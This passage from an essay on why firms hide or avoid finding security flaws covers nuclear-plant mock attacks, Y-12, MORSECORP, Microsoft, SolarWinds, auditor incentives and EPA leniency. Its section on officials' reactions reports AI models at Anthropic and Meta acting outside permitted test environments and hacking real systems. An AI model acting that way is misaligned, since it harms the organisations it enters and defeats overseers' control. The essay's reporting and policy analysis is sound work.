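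The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman thinks the NRC would have accepted the proposal if the September 11 attacks had not made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run the tests itself every three years. Lyman says about 5–10% of plants now fail each year. That is a large improvement on the 1990s, but the government also raised its security requirements after 2001, so regular testing may not explain all of it.

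In April 2026 the NRC returned to the industry's idea. It will finish the current three-year round of tests and then switch to observing a single exercise that each plant runs for itself, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Until then, plants will have a larger role in writing the scenarios. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* presents this as one of several changes that together will halve the resources needed for security inspections while keeping their basic goals.

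There is a reasonable case for spending less on tests that most plants now pass, and the NRC has told its staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines significantly. But a decline will be harder to see when plants supply their own attackers, because a plant can lose fewer mock battles either by improving its defences or by making the attacks easier.

### Test answers and good ratings at Y-12

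Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Feynman opened the colonel's safe, once learned much more about a test than its date. Y-12 stores and processes uranium for the Department of Energy (DOE), which pays private contractors to operate and guard the site.

On June 26, 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two of them. When they won all four, the government's site manager became suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

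The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had been leaking test plans since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose. Some said guards had disabled the sensors that register laser-gun hits, either by putting the batteries in backwards or by covering the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them. Two employees accused of leaking denied it. They pointed out that guards train for attacks on the site's weakest points, which the tests also target, so a colleague could mistake ordinary training for a leak. That could explain some of the stories, but not what happened in June 2003, when the two men saw the actual scenarios.

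The site's next well-known failure was a real break-in early on July 28, 2012, when three protesters cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds Y-12's highly enriched uranium. Guards heard them hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance workers. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The site had planned to spend around $150 million on security that year.

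Y-12 had excellent ratings at the time of the breach. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) traced them to the contractors' assessments of themselves. The government's site office used those assessments in its quarterly reports, and the agency above it used the reports to give the contractors high marks. Someone reading the file would have seen approval from two government offices that were largely repeating what the contractors had said.

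Officials also received less flattering information in a daily list of broken equipment, but neither they nor the contractors assessed how the faults together affected the site's security. Some officials told the inspectors that, under the government's system for supervising contractors, they could no longer intervene if a contractor had identified a fault and put a temporary measure in place, such as sending a guard to look. In a later report, the DOE Office of Inspector General noted that the government had approved Y-12's system for monitoring itself even though the system was not fully effective.

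An outside test had not revealed the problem either. Two months before the break-in, DOE's inspection office found that Y-12 had a high probability of detecting intruders, but the office had tested only the alarm system. On the night of the break-in, several alarms did go off, and the guards responded badly.

A month after the break-in, DOE sent inspectors to examine the guards. One inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that supervisors had given the questions and answers to the guards due to take the test. Those involved said they had thought the document was a training aid. The inspector general doubted this, partly because the document had the word "test" at the top.

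How the supervisors got the test is more relevant to AI. DOE's inspectors had sent it to the site's main contractor to check, because government officials at many sites didn't know enough about the guards' work to check it themselves. An outside assessor who needs a company's experts to design a test faces the same difficulty.

### MORSECORP's 104 and −142

US defence contractors have to rate their computer security on a numerical scale, so the gap between their self-ratings and outside tests can be measured in points. Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements in a NIST document called SP 800-171. The US Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) explains how they score themselves against these requirements.

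A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. It loses five points if the gap could let an attacker seriously exploit the network or steal data, three if the effect is more confined, and one if it is limited or indirect. Only two requirements, on login checks and encryption, allow partial credit. A written security plan carries no points, because nobody can calculate a score without one.

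The remaining 109 requirements consist of 44 worth up to five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. A contractor that met none of them would score −203:

110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203

On the Defense Department's scale, a contractor could meet 83 of the 110 requirements and still score −25, if the 27 it missed were each worth five points. The department automatically assigns a confidence level of "Low" to any score a contractor gives itself.

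MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that works for the US Army and Air Force, gave itself 104. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) records what happened next:

| Date | Score | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 104 | MORSECORP |
| July 2022 | −142 | A consultant that MORSECORP had hired |
| June 2023 | 57 | An outside assessor |
| October 2023 | 82 | An outside assessor |
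| May 2024 | 110 | An outside assessor |

The first two scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313. Some of the difference could be honest disagreement, because the company might have counted unfinished work that the consultant had to ignore. But a score of 104 allows at most six unmet requirements, and the consultant found that about 78% of the requirements, or roughly 86, were unmet or only partly met.

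MORSECORP may have believed its first score. The settlement does not say how the company arrived at it, but the company had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until that same day, which suggests that it rushed the assessment. After the consultant reported in July 2022, the company could no longer claim ignorance, yet it left the score of 104 in the government's database for almost 11 months.

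In January 2023 Kevin Berich sued MORSECORP on the government's behalf, under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of any money recovered. The government subpoenaed the company in March, and the company corrected its score in June. It later agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSECORP accepted these facts as part of the settlement, but the fraud claim remained an allegation.

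The consultant told MORSECORP the truth, as an outside assessor should. The company had a perfect score by May 2024, so the repairs were evidently possible. But its customer didn't know the consultant's result, because it was up to MORSECORP whether to share it.

### Microsoft's explanation of a break-in

After hackers working for China broke into its online email service in 2023, Microsoft published an explanation that it later knew to be wrong. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, describes a serious attack that reached the emails of senior US officials. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

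The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board brought together government officials and outside experts to investigate major incidents. The review noted that the State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It also found that other cloud companies had precautions Microsoft lacked, so the standard it applied was achievable.

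In September 2023 Microsoft said the hackers had probably got the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. By November it had told the board that this account was inaccurate, since it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to.

Microsoft could have said that its first explanation was unproven before it had a better one, though a company that is still investigating may want to wait. For about four months, its customers could reasonably have believed that Microsoft knew how the key got out, when it did not.

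### Why an auditor may not close the gap

A firm that hires an outside auditor usually decides what the auditor will examine, how much to pay and whether to hire the same auditor again. An auditor who reports serious problems risks losing the client to someone more lenient, and may never suffer for missing them because nobody repeats the work. Even an auditor who isn't corrupt may skew the results by giving the client the benefit of the doubt each time the evidence is unclear.

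*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when those incentives change. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which ran for two years.

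Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so an auditor had nothing to gain by pleasing a factory. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system, in which auditors were independent of the factories on paper. The auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

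Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between factories, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues conclude that changing how auditors are paid and supervised can make regulation work better.

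The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the American cases because the researchers chose the factories at random. But the trial changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements. It also addressed dishonesty rather than lack of knowledge, since Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke. Auditors of AI security may be honest and still not know where to look for weaknesses.

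### The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire

Six US companies promised to have outsiders check their work when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names SpaceX in place of xAI and reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026.

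Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company will have its own controls and an internal team to verify that they work. An external auditor or evaluator will then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the results and make sure that problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

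The plan has more in common with the old system in Gujarat than with the new one:

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in the trial | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Presumably the company |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Nobody, as a rule | Independent teams, on a random sample | Nobody, under the four layers |
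| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | A committee of the company's board |

The accord is weaker than even the old system in one respect, because it does not require companies to send the findings to a regulator. An auditor could find, as MORSECORP's consultant did, that a company's defences were much worse than it had claimed and report this to the board, and the public might never find out.

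The companies also have to hire auditors before settling what the auditors should check. Stan reports that they set dates in January for standards on internal controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Without a shared method, one company's auditor might try to steal its model weights while another company's auditor reads its policies, and both companies could say they had passed.

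Outside auditors could still do some good. They will see things that journalists and researchers cannot, and a board committee that receives a damning report will find it hard to claim later that it did not know. Six famous companies also attract much more attention than 473 factories, so an auditor that approves one of the companies shortly before a disaster could lose its reputation. That threat is weaker if nobody learns what the auditor reported.

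Other proposals would require more of the auditor. The elite outside team that RAND recommends at SL3 would help with skill and access, though the company would still pay for it. The criteria that Gekker and colleagues want for each security level would help supply the missing standard. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The companies could borrow the main features of the Gujarat trial without waiting for a law. They already plan to meet regularly to discuss standards. They could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign each of them an auditor at random. That would be difficult if only a few firms have the necessary skill, and some of those firms have other business with the companies. Irregular, for example, assesses AI companies' security but also ran the test environment involved in Anthropic's incidents.

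Repeating an auditor's work would be harder than in Gujarat, where two honest teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two good security teams may find quite different weaknesses in the same network. One solution would be to hide some harmless flaws in a company's systems and count how many the auditor reports. If an auditor reported only 4 out of 20, a short list of real weaknesses would not be very reassuring. The hidden flaws would have to resemble real ones, and nobody who dealt with the auditor could be told where they were.

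### How large is the gap on average?

MORSECORP's 246-point gap is weak evidence about other defence contractors, because the public heard of it only after a whistleblower sued. Break-ins led to the reviews of Y-12 in 2012 and of Microsoft. Nobody has had a reason to write about contractors that scored themselves accurately.

This selection can produce a very misleading average. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 contractors rate themselves correctly and the other 50 overstate their scores by 200 points. The average overstatement is then 10 points:

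(950 × 0 + 50 × 200) ÷ 1,000 = 10

If investigators catch five of the 50, readers of those cases will see a gap of 200. These numbers are made up, and the true average could also be much higher, since investigators may miss most companies that overstate their scores. We can't tell from published cases which is closer to the truth.

The mock attacks on nuclear plants and the Gujarat trial mostly avoid this problem, because the people running them did not choose sites that were already in trouble. In both, a large share of sites that looked acceptable on paper failed an outside check. The results cannot be combined into one figure, because losing a mock battle and reporting false pollution readings are different kinds of failure. Neither result comes from a technology company.

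The Defense Department may already have the data for a better estimate. In its most thorough type of assessment, a contractor scores itself and government assessors then check that score, which produces two scores for the same company on the same scale. The department's newer certification programme, set out in the eCFR, also uses one scoring method for self-assessments and certifications. If the department published the average difference between the two scores, that figure would probably understate the gap at companies that nobody checks, because a contractor that expects government assessors has good reason to be careful.

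## Legal and commercial reasons for silence, and rewards for self-reporting

MORSECORP paid a consultant for an honest score, which later became part of the government's case against the company. A contractor that foresaw this might decide not to hire a consultant. Its managers could reach that decision by calculating that an assessment would cost more than it saved, even if they were not proud, defensive or used to a known fault.

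### When looking pays

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to pay for a vulnerability assessment of one of its systems. The decision depends on seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the system has a serious flaw
- q, the chance that an attacker will exploit the flaw if the firm leaves it alone
- L, the firm's loss if that happens
- f, the cost of fixing the flaw
- r, the chance that someone later uses the written finding against the firm
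- D, the damage to the firm if they do
- c, the cost of the assessment

If the flaw exists, finding and fixing it saves the firm qL on average, and costs it f plus rD. Since the flaw exists only with probability p, the assessment pays if

p(qL − f − rD) > c

Say that p is 0.5, q is 0.1, L is $100 million, f is $4 million and c is $1 million. If nobody can use the finding against the firm, the left-hand side in millions of dollars is

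0.5 × (0.1 × 100 − 4) = 3

The firm gains $3 million from an assessment that costs $1 million, so it should look. Now add a 10% chance that the finding will cost it $50 million in court, which makes rD $5 million:

0.5 × (10 − 4 − 5) = 0.5

The assessment now costs twice what it is worth, so the firm is better off not knowing. In this invented example, the answer changes once rD passes $4 million.

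The formula assumes that the assessor always finds the flaw and that the repair always works, so it overstates the benefit of looking. But ignorance can also hurt a firm in court, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful firm would have looked. D should therefore include only the extra damage from having known. If a court would punish ignorance as severely as knowledge, D is close to zero and the firm has no legal reason to avoid looking.

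L also leaves out harm to anyone but the firm. Suppose the break-in would cost customers and strangers another $200 million that the firm never has to pay. For everyone together, the assessment is worth

0.5 × (0.1 × 300 − 4) = 13

or 13 times its cost. This sum omits rD because damages mostly move money from the firm to the people it harmed. Society would clearly want the firm to look, but the firm would still refuse.

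The threat of lawsuits gives the firm more reason to look for flaws if victims can collect for any break-in, whatever the firm knew beforehand, because that raises L. But if victims can collect only by proving that the firm knew about the flaw, the threat raises D and makes the firm less willing to look.

### The Capital One report

American firms have two main legal ways to keep a security finding out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a firm or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both can extend to a security consultant who works for the lawyers.

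In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had accessed the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired outside lawyers within a day of confirming the breach, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). The lawyers engaged Mandiant, a security firm already under contract to investigate incidents for the bank. The terms stayed the same, except that Mandiant would take directions from the lawyers and deliver its report to them.

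Customers sued and asked for the report, which Capital One said was work product. Under the court's test, a lawsuit must have been a real likelihood when the firm created the document, and the firm must show that it would not have created essentially the same document anyway. Capital One met only the first condition. It had arranged to buy such an investigation before any breach, and had first paid for it from a budget for "business critical" expenses. It had also shared the report with its board, its regulators, its auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

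These facts hurt the bank in court, but a firm that wanted to learn from a break-in would also line up investigators in advance and let the people who run its systems read the findings. Capital One objected that the ruling would encourage companies to drop their standing contracts or call in investigators who didn't know their networks. The district judge answered in a footnote that companies could use a different vendor, a different team or a different scope of work. That may protect the lawyers' copy of the findings, but the engineers still need a report they can read.

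The ruling still has a sensible basis. A bank needs to know how an intruder got in even if nobody can sue it, so a report on the break-in is an ordinary business document. The 100 million people whose data the intruder reached also had good reason to want the report.

Courts have not settled whether legal privilege protects a forensic firm's report on a breach. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a post on DataBreaches.net, relays two lawyers' list of three American cases from 2021 to 2023 in which courts narrowed the protection. The lawyers advise companies to assume that privilege will not cover what they write to a forensic firm. An Australian court reasoned similarly in a case about a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank, according to Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*. But Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity* notes that several American opinions still support protection.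 A firm therefore has to decide whether to commission a report without knowing how likely a court is to protect it.

D can be very large. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, a California privacy law lets plaintiffs claim $100 to $750 for each affected person. A breach affecting a million Californians could therefore cost a firm between $100 million and $750 million. If a written finding would turn a losing claim for the lowest amount into a winning one, D is $100 million. In the example above, a 4% chance of that would be enough to cancel the gain from looking.

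### What lawyers ask investigators not to write

After the Capital One ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell suggested that companies consider whether they needed a written report at all. Many lawyers seem to advise against one. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people who deal with security breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. One lawyer estimated that clients received written reports 75% of the time before the ruling and have received them at most 25% of the time since.

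Lawyers were more willing to ask investigators for a written report if the client's security had been good. One explained that some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". The firms with the most to learn may therefore keep the worst records, and anyone who later collects the existing reports will get too favourable a picture of the industry.

Several lawyers especially wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. One described a client that receives nine recommendations, carries out three, and then suffers a second break-in that one of the other six would have stopped. Many lawyers thought it was enough for investigators to give the same advice in conversation, but the investigators mostly disagreed. Employees leave and take what they heard with them, and a technology manager who wants money for a repair has no document to show the board. One investigator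 also objected that reading 7,000 network addresses aloud was impractical.

Speaking instead of writing can still be a firm's best choice. Suppose it cuts rD from $5 million to $1 million, but staff then carry out only 60% of the repairs:

0.5 × (0.6 × (10 − 4) − 1) = 1.3

Looking for flaws is worthwhile for the firm again, but only barely, and four out of ten of the flaws the assessors found remain unfixed. The firm has avoided most of its legal risk, partly at its customers' expense.

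The lawyers had some good reasons too. They complained that security firms often include boilerplate recommendations to sell more work. Some preferred to bring in new investigators after a breach because the existing security firm might play down its own earlier mistakes. Other interviewees suspected that lawyers stress privilege because it keeps them in charge of a profitable business.

The law is clearer and less favourable to the firm for security assessments made before a break-in than for investigations after one, since courts rarely protect routine assessments from disclosure. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they softened such assessments or tried to prevent damning ones. One had told the assessors to leave a terrible report in draft, and another said that the most negative reports never reached the client. These lawyers thought assessors exaggerated, with pages of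 red warnings, to frighten companies into buying more services.

Most interviewees nevertheless doubted that fear of lawsuits stops many firms from looking for flaws. One lawyer reasoned that an attacker is very unlikely to use the exact flaw that an assessment found. In the formula, this means that r is usually small.

The interviews are therefore much better evidence that law changes what firms write down than that it stops them from looking for weaknesses. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is. They also chose not to interview companies' general counsels, who would be more likely than outside breach specialists to know when a company had decided not to order an assessment.

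### SolarWinds and its internal criticism

A finding can also become evidence against the person who wrote it. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had planted a vulnerability in Orion, its main product, exposing up to 18,000 customers. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, with fraud. The SEC (2023) alleged that they had told investors only about generic risks while knowing about specific failings. Much of its evidence came from inside the company. In 2018 an engineer wrote that the remote access system was "not very secure". Brown said in a presentation that year that the company's critical assets were "in a very vulnerable state". One of his subordinates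 concluded, "We're so far from being a security minded company."

A firm should want its staff to write remarks like these. Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations (2024), a group of more than fifty people and organizations, warned the court in a brief that the case could make security staff keep their doubts to themselves. The group argued that the case could even discourage routine self-assessments, because the SEC had cited SolarWinds' voluntary ones. Its members had an interest in the outcome, since they could be the next defendants. The group gave no count of cancelled assessments, and said only that the case had "probably" chilled some discussion already.

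Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024) explain in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* that Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. Their law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds on behalf of two business groups. The judge found that SolarWinds' filings had warned investors of its risks in stark terms, and that the SEC was judging some of the company's decisions in hindsight. He also found it ironic that the SEC accused Brown of hiding risks from senior managers while relying on evidence that he had repeatedly raised risks with them.

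The one claim that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which told customers that the company strictly limited employees' access to its network and enforced a password policy. According to the SEC, the company in fact gave out access to the whole network almost indiscriminately. A researcher had also warned it that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. The judge thought the SEC had given ample grounds for believing that Brown knew the statement was false.

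The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. In November the SEC dropped the case for good before trial, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says that the decision was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the dismissal doesn't address what may have changed.

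Brown was a defendant for two years in a case built partly on his own warnings, which could make any security officer hesitate to write more of them. But the ruling gives firms a narrower reason for fear than the complaint did, because the surviving claim depended on the contrast between the internal criticism and a specific public promise. Under the judge's reasoning, a company that writes harsh internal assessments would have much less to worry about if its public claims were modest, and it can easily correct a web page that claims too much.

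The judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed the claims about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts because those statements were too vague for an investor to rely on. A company with careful lawyers could conclude that it is safer to say it takes security seriously than to say how it controls access to its network. It would then tell its customers less than SolarWinds did, though what it told them would be less likely to be false.

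Keeping all internal criticism out of court would be the wrong way to solve this problem, because firms could then make almost any claim about their security without penalty. Customers could not see how SolarWinds granted access to its network, so only the company's internal documents could show that the Security Statement was wrong and that managers knew it. Similarly, without the consultant's score of −142, MORSECORP's score of 104 would have looked like an honest error.

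The security officers' brief does not fully answer this. It says that professionals would read a security statement as a description of policy, not a guarantee that nobody ever breaks it. That is a fair defence of a company with occasional lapses, but the SEC alleged widespread failures lasting years, which a customer who read the statement would have had no reason to expect.

### How officials reacted to AI companies' admissions

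In 2026, besides the subpoena from Alabama, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in brought requests from other states' attorneys general to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. Such requests make it much riskier for a company to delete what its staff have already written, and so raise r for every email about the incident, including those in which employees had given warnings.

Anthropic's disclosure of its test incidents led to letters from Congress. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar led a request for the logs and answers to a list of questions. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs, and had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment or whether it had told anyone about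 those events. He also asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before the review began, and set a deadline of September 15.

Casar built part of his case from Anthropic's own statements, which he could not have done if the company had said nothing. He used its account of Mythos 5's reasoning. Because Anthropic had started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, he also inferred that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents.

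Casar also cited the full technical report that OpenAI had published a week earlier, and asked Anthropic to commit to one of comparable depth. When one company publishes a detailed account, the others may be asked why they stayed quiet, and a company that comes forward second shares the attention with the first. This may be partly why the admissions came close together. According to Axios, Meta, too, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

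Casar's questions had merit, even if they also punished Anthropic for its honesty. He asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents, and it later found a fourth. A letter from one member of Congress carries no fine, and so far as the letters show, D consisted of embarrassment and the work of answering. But managers at another company could still notice that Anthropic's admission led to a longer list of demands.

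### Share sales and delays

An AI company that sells shares to the public comes under the same securities law as SolarWinds and has to describe its risks to investors. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that a stark but general warning will often be enough. Downes and colleagues explain that courts have found companies liable for such warnings in one narrow circumstance, when the company described something as possible after it had already happened. A company whose models have escaped from a test environment would therefore take a legal risk if it told investors only that they might escape.

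Bad news also costs a company more when it is about to sell shares. A company raising $10 billion would receive $500 million less if a damaging report lowered the share price by 5%. Its managers would have a strong reason to delay a security assessment until after the sale, or to finish it long before.

Security also takes time, which matters to companies racing to release the best model. In the formula, f includes the cost of delay. Suppose a repair costs $4 million in labour and delays a release by a week, at a cost of $10 million in sales. Then f is $14 million, more than the $10 million the repair saves. The firm would leave the flaw open even if it knew about it, so an assessment would only create a record that the firm had knowingly accepted the danger.

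A subsidy or a common rule could change this. Gekker and colleagues favour public investment in security measures that no single company can justify commercially, and the experts they consulted ranked sharing information about incidents as the second most important priority in AI security. If every company had to make the same repair before a release, none would fall behind its competitors by waiting, and delay would cost much less.

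Companies may also have underestimated L. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of one called Astra after the Hugging Face break-in. Casar wrote that the company had also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. A company that skips a security review to save a week can lose far more time if something goes wrong. But managers in a close race may prefer a small chance of a long delay to a certain short one.

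### Confidentiality and concealment

A firm that keeps quiet about a flaw it has not yet fixed may be protecting its customers from attackers. Judge Engelmayer acknowledged that very specific warnings to investors could end up "arming malevolent actors". The SEC had said in 2018 that it did not expect companies to publish technical details that would make their systems easier to attack.

Companies also have too many flaws to announce one by one. Software companies publicly reported almost 29,000 vulnerabilities in 2023, according to the brief by the Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations, and a large organization may be working on hundreds or thousands at any moment. Companies can report a vulnerability in confidence to CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity agency, which coordinates the public announcement so that users first have time to test and install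 a fix.

Firms can use the same arguments to hide flaws indefinitely. To tell justified confidentiality from concealment, outsiders can ask who the firm told, when it told them, and whether the secrecy will end. A firm with an honest reason for secrecy has no need to hide the flaw from people who can help fix it or whom it endangers, provided they can keep it confidential. The firm should tell them as soon as they could do something useful, and should be able to name a date or event after which it will tell everyone else.

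| Case | Who was told, and when | How the secrecy ended |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP's score of −142 | The company did not correct its score with the government, its customer, for almost 11 months | It corrected the score after a subpoena |
| OpenAI's 2023 breach | OpenAI did not tell the public | A newspaper reported it in July 2024 |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations within a week of starting its review | Anthropic published an account but kept the logs |

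MORSECORP's silence fails on every question. The government had good reason to want the true score and could have kept it secret. OpenAI's silence is harder to judge. Telling the public would have carried little danger once the company had closed the hacker's way in, but few outsiders may have needed to know, because the company said that the hacker had taken no customer data. OpenAI does badly on the last question, because nothing suggests that it would have ended the secrecy without the newspaper.

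Anthropic does well on the first two questions, at least for the incidents it had found. Its dispute with Casar is about the logs it withheld. He argued that without them, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have stopped the models. The logs could also contain working methods of attack and private details of the organizations that the models entered, which would be good reasons not to publish them in full. Letting METR see confidential material partly addresses both concerns. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to name a date, as the test would require.

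The test works less well for a flaw that nobody knows how to repair, because a company could truthfully say for years that publication would help attackers. Such a flaw may have to stay secret from the public, which makes it even more important that a regulator or another independent body knows about it. The company should not be the only judge of whether a repair is possible.

### Leniency for firms that confess

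Governments can encourage firms to report their own faults by reducing the penalty for those that do, which is called leniency. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency since 1995 under its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes the firm according to how serious the violation was. A firm that meets nine conditions pays none of the second part. If it meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic search, the second part is reduced by 75%.

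The conditions keep the offer from becoming a general pardon. The firm has to report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60. It must also report the problem before the government or a plaintiff would have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. The EPA also says it will not ask for a firm's audit report to start an investigation, which lowers r even for firms that never report violations.

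In the formula, leniency reduces the part of D that the regulator controls. Go back to the firm that faced a 10% chance of $50 million in damage. If $30 million of this were government fines and the rest private claims, and the regulator waived the fines, rD would fall from $5 million to $2 million:

0.5 × (10 − 4 − 2) = 2

Waiving fines for firms that report their own weaknesses would make it worthwhile to look for them again. But to earn the waiver, the firm has to disclose what it found, and private plaintiffs may then learn of it too. If reporting makes the $20 million in private claims certain, the firm would lose four times the $5 million it expects to lose by staying silent, so even a complete waiver of fines would not persuade it to report.

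A greater risk of getting caught can change the firm's mind. If inspections raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 60%, silence costs $30 million on average, so confession at $20 million becomes the cheaper choice. The firm could still try to stay ignorant, and inspectors have to close off that option by penalizing flaws that a firm didn't know about. Not looking then also costs $30 million on average if the flaw exists, and looking and confessing is worth

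0.5 × (10 − 4 + 30 − 20) = 8

which is well above the $1 million cost of the assessment. The firm might do better still by repairing the flaw and telling nobody. For outsiders this is often an acceptable result, but a repair does not undo an incident that has already happened or a false statement that the firm has already made. Leniency is most useful for these.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined how American industrial sites responded to the EPA's offer. Sites were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. They were also more likely to do so if they had legal immunity for what they reported. Both results are consistent with firms weighing the risk of being caught against the penalty for confessing.

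In their later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Short and Toffel examined whether firms that confessed then behaved better. Regulators shifted their attention away from these firms, which would have been a mistake if the confessions were insincere, but on average the firms went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Unlike Duflo and colleagues, who randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat, Short and Toffel did not choose at random which firms confessed, so some of these firms might already have been improving.

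The threat of punishment may get a firm to confess without changing its behavior for long. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Firms with a poor record were less likely to follow through. Leniency therefore seems to work worst on the companies that most need to improve, and it cannot replace inspections.

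Firms can also abuse leniency by confessing to minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations firms reported under the EPA's policy tended to be minor and often concerned record-keeping. A firm can use such reports to build goodwill and draw inspectors away from something worse. It can also delay confessing until it expects to be caught, or treat the reduced fine as a fee for breaking the rule. The EPA's conditions address these last two abuses fairly well, since they require prompt reports, exclude repeat violations and leave the firm with no profit from its offence. Trivial confessions are harder to stop, because a regulator can't easily refuse a true report.

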